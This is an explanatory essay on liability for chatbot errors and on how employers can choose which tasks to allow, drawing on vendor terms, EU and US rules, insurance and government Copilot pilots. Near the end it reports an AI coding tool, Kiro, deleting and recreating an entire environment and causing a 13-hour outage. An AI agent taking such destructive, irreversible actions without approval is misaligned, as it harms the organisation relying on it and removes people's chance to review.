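If a lawyer relies on a chatbot's wrong answer, her client can sue her but would find it much harder to sue the vendor. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, points out that a malpractice claim normally requires some agreement to give legal advice, and OpenAI says it gives none. This matters most to people without a lawyer, who have nobody else to sue. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer quoted there, says OpenAI might even sue a user who accused it of malpractice, arguing that the user had broken its terms. He also doubts that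 anyone yet knows whether the terms will work as a defence.

A vendor could face a different problem if giving legal advice through a chatbot counted as practising law without a licence. The definition of practising law varies among American states. In 2014, South Carolina's highest court found that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was not practising law when it helped customers fill in forms with their own information. A chatbot that tells a tenant whether to withhold her rent is doing much more than helping her fill in a form.

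New York Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, would make companies that operate chatbots liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give, in law, medicine and several other fields. They would be liable even if they told users they were talking to a machine. Anyone offering such a chatbot in New York would need to check whether the bill has become law, because a disclaimer that works elsewhere might not protect them there.

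### When the law overrides a disclaimer

Many countries refuse to enforce some disclaimers even if the user agreed to them. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act lets a business exclude liability for negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable, and never if the negligence causes death or injury. A Business Times article argues that a standard clause denying responsibility for AI errors would probably fail this test. By its reasoning, if a lawyer is negligent when she trusts a chatbot without checking, a bank is arguably negligent when it lets one mislead customers. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers have special duties to the court, but a bank, unlike its customers, can test the chatbot before they use it.

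EU law protects consumers from standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance between the parties. Pandit and colleagues consider the chatbot terms potentially unfair under this test because the vendor controls the model, yet the user is liable for the output and gets no guidance on how to prevent a harmful answer. A court would still have to examine each clause. These consumer rules don't protect a company that buys a chatbot for its staff.

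The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) goes further by barring manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability under it. The directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

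The directive covers only some losses, and only those of individuals. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a tax penalty or a lost lawsuit, or discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. A patient injured by a medical chatbot might therefore have a claim, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a chatbot would need to rely on another law.

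It is also uncertain whether a false answer makes a chatbot defective. Under the directive's introductory text, software is a product but information is not. An Austrian newspaper reader suffered a skin reaction after following a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that a chatbot's answer is likewise only information. The injured person could reply that the software itself generated the answer, whereas a newspaper only carries its columnist's words. The second argument seems better to me, but no court is bound to accept it.

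Warnings still matter under the directive even though a contract can't exclude liability. A court deciding whether a product was defective considers how the company presented it, including its instructions. A vendor that advertised a chatbot for health questions would have trouble relying on small print that says not to use it for health questions. A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage.

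### Insurance and guarantees

An organisation that can't pass the loss to its vendor can try to insure against it, but some insurers have been moving to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. Wrong professional advice usually comes under professional liability insurance, so a law firm has to ask its professional liability insurer whether its policy covers work done with a chatbot.

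Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a tool first, and the policy can pay out if the tool's performance later falls below the assessed level. If a chatbot was wrong in 5% of cases when assessed, a single wrong answer would not be enough for a payout, but a rise to 15% might be. The policy doesn't cover every mistake, but it is closer to a guarantee of accuracy than anything in the vendors' standard terms.

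Khater expects insurers to change vendors' contracts faster than regulators will. He predicts that insurers will ask customers for evidence that the vendor shares the risk, and that customers whose vendors refuse to share it will struggle to get adequate cover. But a vendor with enough demand for its product could refuse for a long time.

### Who has a reason to test and who has a reason to check

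The rules on who pays for errors also affect how many occur. Suppose a vendor's customers use its chatbot for a million pieces of work a year, 1% of the drafts are wrong, and the customers' reviewers catch 70% of those. If each of the remaining 3,000 errors costs $2,000, the annual loss is $6 million. The vendor could halve the chatbot's error rate by spending $1 million on testing, which would save its customers $3 million.

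If customers bear the whole loss, the vendor gains from this spending only if they pay more for a better chatbot or would otherwise leave. They may do neither, because they can't easily see how often the chatbot is wrong. A vendor that had to pay for the errors would do the testing, but its customers would then have less reason to pay for careful review. If their reviewers caught only 20% of the errors, the annual loss would be $8 million even with the better chatbot, which is more than the loss when the vendor paid nothing.

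| | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of drafts wrong | $6 million | $16 million |
| 0.5% of drafts wrong | $3 million | $8 million |

The best result requires the vendor to test and the customer to check, so each needs to bear some of the loss. A warranty for a specific task could achieve this. The vendor might promise that no more than 0.5% of drafts would be wrong on a test both sides had agreed on in advance, and pay if it missed that target. The customer would bear the cost of the errors its reviewers let through. The test would also give the customer an error rate for its own kind of work.

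Making the vendor pay only when it is negligent is another compromise. The vendor has to take reasonable care, and the user still has a reason to check because the vendor won't pay for every mistake. But courts often judge reasonable care by what the industry does, and Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the largest company, more or less sets that standard. If no leading vendor tests its chatbot on tenancy law, a tenant will find it hard to prove that the failure to test was negligent.

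Air Canada was clearly better placed than its passengers to prevent Moffatt's loss. It knew its own fare policy and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against it, while every passenger would have had to make the same check separately. A lawyer, however, is better placed than the vendor to check her citations, because she can look up the cases in a database and the vendor doesn't know which ones she will file.

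The incentive to prevent errors is weakest when the loss falls on someone who can neither test the chatbot nor check its answers. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a chatbot ranked her, so the employer and the vendor may never face a claim, even if the law is clear about which of them should pay.

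## How an organisation can decide which tasks to allow

An organisation usually can't change a vendor's standard terms, but it can choose which tasks to give a chatbot. It can more easily decide whether staff may use one product for one task, with a particular check, than whether a chatbot is safe for important work in general, which is too broad a question for it to answer. The examples here are summarising a meeting, drafting a contract clause and ranking job applicants. The numbers in them are assumptions unless a source is named.

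### The product and its terms

The employer first has to establish which product staff will use and under which contract. From October to December 2024, the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot. It considered this product safer for government information than Copilot Chat, which staff could also use. According to the department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), people who had tried to learn the rules confused the two products. Many who were unsure of the rules were too cautious and used the tool less than they could have. An approval should therefore name the edition, the type of account and the contract, because approving "Copilot" alone would leave staff just as unsure.

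Next, the employer lists what the terms forbid. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could affect that person legally or materially, such as making employment decisions. The clause has no exception for output that somebody has checked. A recruiter with a personal ChatGPT account therefore can't use it to rank applicants, even if she also reads every application, or use its summaries of their CVs to choose whom to interview. She can have it draft the job advertisement, because that isn't about any applicant.

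The clause can also affect meeting summaries. A summary of a planning meeting is normally harmless, but a summary of a disciplinary hearing is about a person, and her employer might use it to dismiss her. Output such as a contract clause usually isn't about a person, but a lawyer still has to review it because the same terms say output is no substitute for professional advice. An employer with OpenAI's separate agreement for business customers has to check that agreement and the usage policies instead.

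### What an undetected error would do

The employer should estimate the harm an error would cause if nobody reviewed the output. Otherwise it may call a dangerous task safe because it expects reviewers to catch errors that they will miss. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for American federal agencies, takes a similar approach in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum counts the risks of AI whether the AI informs a decision or makes it, and whether or not a person oversees the AI.

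If a meeting summary gives the wrong deadline, someone who attended will probably notice within a day or two and can easily correct it. If the summary is the only record of what a client agreed to, an error is harder to notice and correct. A bad contract clause is easy to correct until both sides sign. After that, the company needs the other side's consent to change it, and it may discover the error only when a dispute arises years later.

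A wrong ranking denies an applicant a job, and the employer can rarely undo that once it has hired somebody else. The employer will also rarely discover the mistake, because it never sees how well the people it rejected would have worked. Ranking applicants is therefore the most dangerous of the three tasks, although a single wrong meeting summary could occasionally do more damage.

OMB requires agencies to put such judgements in writing before they deploy AI for uses it calls high-impact. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and cover data quality, possible harm and cost. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it. A small firm could do this on one page. The signature makes one person responsible for allowing the task before anyone can blame the reviewer for an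 error.

### Testing on the organisation's own cases

A published error rate may not apply to the employer's documents or to the way its staff write instructions. The employer can run its own test without access to the underlying model. OMB tells agencies without that access to query the service and observe the output, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

An organisation could test meeting summaries by having someone who attended list the decisions and deadlines before seeing the chatbot's version, then count what it got wrong or left out. For contract clauses, lawyers could test the chatbot on old contracts whose problems they already know, including some that give an ordinary word a special definition twenty pages before using it. Ordinary staff should write the chatbot's instructions for both tests, because they will be writing them once it is in regular use.

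Rankings are much harder to test because there is no agreed right answer. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute, since they may reflect the employer's past prejudices. The employer can ask several recruiters to rank the same applicants independently, then check whether the chatbot differs from them more than they differ from one another. It can also change the applicants' names or the order of their applications, and the chatbot fails if its ranking changes. Passing this test shows only that the ranking is stable in those respects, so it could still be wrong.

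Small tests can reject a chatbot more easily than they can approve one. Suppose it makes no serious errors in 100 test cases. The highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the solution of

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 3%. If the firm then used the chatbot 1,000 times a year, it could still get 30 serious errors. To bring the limit down to 1%, it would need about 300 cases without an error.

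A pilot provides more cases, but it can harm real people. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The people affected should be able to opt out where possible. A safer pilot for hiring would have the chatbot rank job applicants while recruiters decided without seeing the ranking.

### Whether checking leaves any saving

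The trade department asked everyone in its Copilot pilot to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If someone discarded the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted all the time spent on it as a loss. This greatly reduced some of the time savings.

| Task | Mean hours saved, as reported | Mean hours saved, adjusted |
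|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing a document | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Preparing slides | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjusted figures are still uncertain. Only 32% of participants returned a usable diary, 82% of those had volunteered for the pilot, and all of them were estimating. So the evaluators also watched 11 people work, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes for the others. They also made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. In data analysis they were both slower and less accurate. With two or three people in each group, these differences could simply reflect who took part, but the slide results show why an employer should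 measure accuracy as well as time.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Of the staff who kept diaries, 22% had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% had not. Some people admitted they didn't check everything, particularly when they weren't going to share the output. Microsoft has changed Copilot since 2024, so a new trial might find larger time savings and fewer errors. An Australian government trial from the same year, described in *Evaluation findings*, similarly found that checking and editing cancelled some of the time saved.

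Meeting summaries probably still save time after a proper check. The average saving was 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. If the diarists left checking out of their estimates and a participant needs 10 minutes to compare the summary with her notes, the firm would still save 32 minutes.

The contract clause is a closer case. Suppose a lawyer needs 50 minutes to write a clause and 30 minutes to check a draft against the rest of the contract, and has to rewrite one draft in four. The average saving is

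50 − 30 − (0.25 × 50) = 7.5 minutes.

If checking takes 40 minutes, she loses 2.5 minutes per clause. The firm can time its lawyers during the test to see which figure is closer. It could also have the chatbot adapt a clause its lawyers have already approved and mark every change. The result would be quicker to check, though a lawyer might adapt the clause almost as quickly herself.

The pilot provides little guidance on legal work. The evaluators concluded that Copilot suited legal and policy roles less well, and one person told them that in legal text "it's important that every word is right". But they interviewed nobody in a legal role, according to an annex to the evaluation, so the conclusion presumably comes from people who deal with legal text in other jobs.

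Using the chatbot to rank job applications saves no time if recruiters review the ranking properly, because they still have to read every application. The employer saves time only if recruiters leave some applications unread, and then the chatbot is in effect rejecting those applicants by itself.

### Naming a reviewer and deciding when to stop

The reviewer should be a named person with the time to check the output and the power to reject it. For a meeting summary, the reviewer can be anyone who attended. For the clause, it should be the lawyer responsible for the contract, since another lawyer may not know what the client wanted.

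After launch, the employer needs to check a sample of the documents the chatbot helped to write, so it has to know which ones they are. In the Australian trial, 61% of managers couldn't confidently identify Copilot's output. The UK trade department had a disclaimer for staff to add to work done with AI. Nobody mentioned it in the interviews, but some staff added it while the evaluators were watching. Labelling the documents automatically would be more dependable than expecting staff to remember.

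An organisation should decide before launch how many errors would make it suspend the chatbot, because later it will be tempted to explain errors away. Suppose it tolerates serious errors in 2% of its meeting summaries after review, and checks 50 of them at random each month. At that error rate, it would find an average of one serious error a month. If it suspends the chatbot whenever it finds four or more, it will do so needlessly in about 2% of months. If the error rate rises to 10%, it has a 75% chance of reaching that threshold in any given month, but the chance is only about 24% if the rate rises to 5%. It would have to check more summaries to notice small changes quickly.

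An error rate is of little use for contract clauses, because a firm may draft only a few each month and a single mistake can be expensive. The firm could instead suspend the task after one serious error that the lawyer missed, and resume only when it understood why she missed it. In both cases, the firm has to repeat the test when the vendor replaces the model. OMB defines a significant modification partly as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading.

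With these assumptions, the three tasks lead to different rules.

| | Meeting summary | Contract clause | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Allow for ordinary meetings | Allow as a draft, if timing shows a saving | Refuse |
| Review | A participant, before anyone acts on it | The responsible lawyer, before it leaves the firm | Recruiters read the applications themselves |
| Reason to suspend | Four serious errors in 50 | One serious error that passed review | Not applicable |
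| Main exception | Disciplinary hearings | Clauses outside the lawyer's field | Job advertisements are allowed |

An employer with different terms, better tests and enough recruiters might reasonably allow the ranking as a second opinion. It would then need to review a random sample of the applicants it rejected as well as those it interviewed.

### What happened to the American rules

US federal agencies have been working on decisions of this kind since March 2024, for all AI, not just chatbots. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced an earlier one but kept many of its requirements. Its stricter rules apply only when AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, job or safety. Agencies must then test the system, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where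 appropriate, offer affected people an appeal. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the AI, although its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs had documented its compliance for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from active use. But several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

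Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy decided that Microsoft 365 Copilot at one of its laboratories was no longer high-impact, which exempted it from the requirements. That decision may have been right, since staff probably use Copilot mostly for routine documents. Small Business Administration managers said a pilot to flag fraudulent pandemic loans was not high-impact, but the agency's inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. An employer that copies the American approach should have someone other than the tool's sponsor decide which rules apply.

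Agencies also failed to document some of the work. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* describes a watchdog's review of five high-impact systems that the IRS uses to select cases. Two had no impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality tests, though staff said they had checked the data. These results show that a rule with a deadline can make agencies withdraw some systems, but they don't show whether the remaining systems make fewer mistakes.

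The rules on hiring have since become looser in practice. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that using AI to evaluate applicants usually isn't high-impact. Its director, Kupor (2026), warned in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that agencies may be compromising the efficiency and quality of their hiring by not adopting AI.

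FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that the AI's output is no longer a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the logic, because that review gives the decision its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that agencies won't have to test a tool that assesses and recommends candidates, even though it will probably have a large influence on who gets the job.

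OPM is right in principle, because an official who has reached her own view doesn't depend on the AI. But people who see an AI's answer first often adopt it, so an agency can't assume that the official's review is independent. The best way to find out is to test it, for instance by giving her some deliberately bad rankings. Yet the exemption removes the duty to test on the ground that the review is independent.

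### When the system acts

A chatbot that only gives advice leaves time for review, because nothing happens until a person uses the answer. An agent can act on its own mistake before anyone reviews it. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after its AI coding tool, Kiro, deleted and recreated an entire coding environment, according to eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*. If the tool had only suggested the deletion, an engineer could have refused. Tessl's *A high blast radius* reports that Amazon called its cloud incidents "user error, not AI error". Even if Amazon is right, the outage gives other companies a reason to limit what an agent can delete.

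Amazon's shopping site also had outages in March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that a senior vice-president planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement existed, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that Amazon blamed an engineer's action for the AI-related incident. If so, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented it, because a person can also do damage by acting on an AI tool's advice. Since Amazon denies having the rule, its experience is not evidence that senior approval works.

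If an action can't be undone, someone has to review it before the system takes it. Checking a sample of last month's meeting summaries is a reasonable way to find errors, but the same check on deleted files would come too late to recover them. Tasks also become riskier when the system completes them itself. An agent might email a meeting summary to a client, send a contract clause to the other side, or tell applicants they have been rejected. The organisation can instead let the agent prepare the message and have a person review and send it.

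Making an agent ask for approval at every step is a poor solution, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests will probably start to approve them without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, four of them for irreversible actions, and an employee has 20 minutes to review them. She has six seconds per request if she reviews them all, but five minutes per request if the agent asks only about the four irreversible actions. The organisation has to decide in advance which actions need approval and enforce this through the agent's permissions, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask.

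Employers can also make more actions reversible, for example by having the agent archive files instead of deleting them, or by holding outgoing emails for an hour. They can limit losses by capping what it can spend. OMB requires a fail-safe for high-impact AI where practicable, but recognises that requiring human approval sometimes stops a system from doing its job. A safety system that has to shut down a machine at once can't wait for approval, so the employer has to rely on testing beforehand and a safe default.

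### A ban or permission with conditions

A complete ban is simple to explain, and it may be right for an organisation that can't test a chatbot or spare anyone to review its output. But many employees will probably use chatbots anyway, as the Melbourne survey suggests. A recruiter who ranks applicants with a personal ChatGPT account breaks the consumer terms, and her employer has no record of it.

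Giving employees an official tool isn't enough to stop them from using personal ones. Gartner found that most Australian employees with an official tool used both. The surveys can't show whether bans lead people to use personal accounts. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar workplaces before and after a ban.

Bans also disadvantage the people who benefit most from the tools. In the UK pilot, neurodivergent staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. A user with a hearing disability said she could relax in meetings because she no longer feared missing something. Disabled users in particular found it hard to readjust when the pilot ended. An employer that bans chatbots because they are bad at ranking applicants would also take away the meeting summaries.

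A ban on particular tasks avoids this if staff know about it. Some participants in the pilot hadn't read the security guidance or thought it didn't apply to their jobs. An employer could put the rule where people do the work, for example as a notice in the recruitment system against putting applications into a chatbot. Staff can follow such a rule more easily if the employer also provides an approved tool for the tasks it allows and lets them report mistakes without punishment. If they fear punishment, they may hide errors that the employer needs to count.
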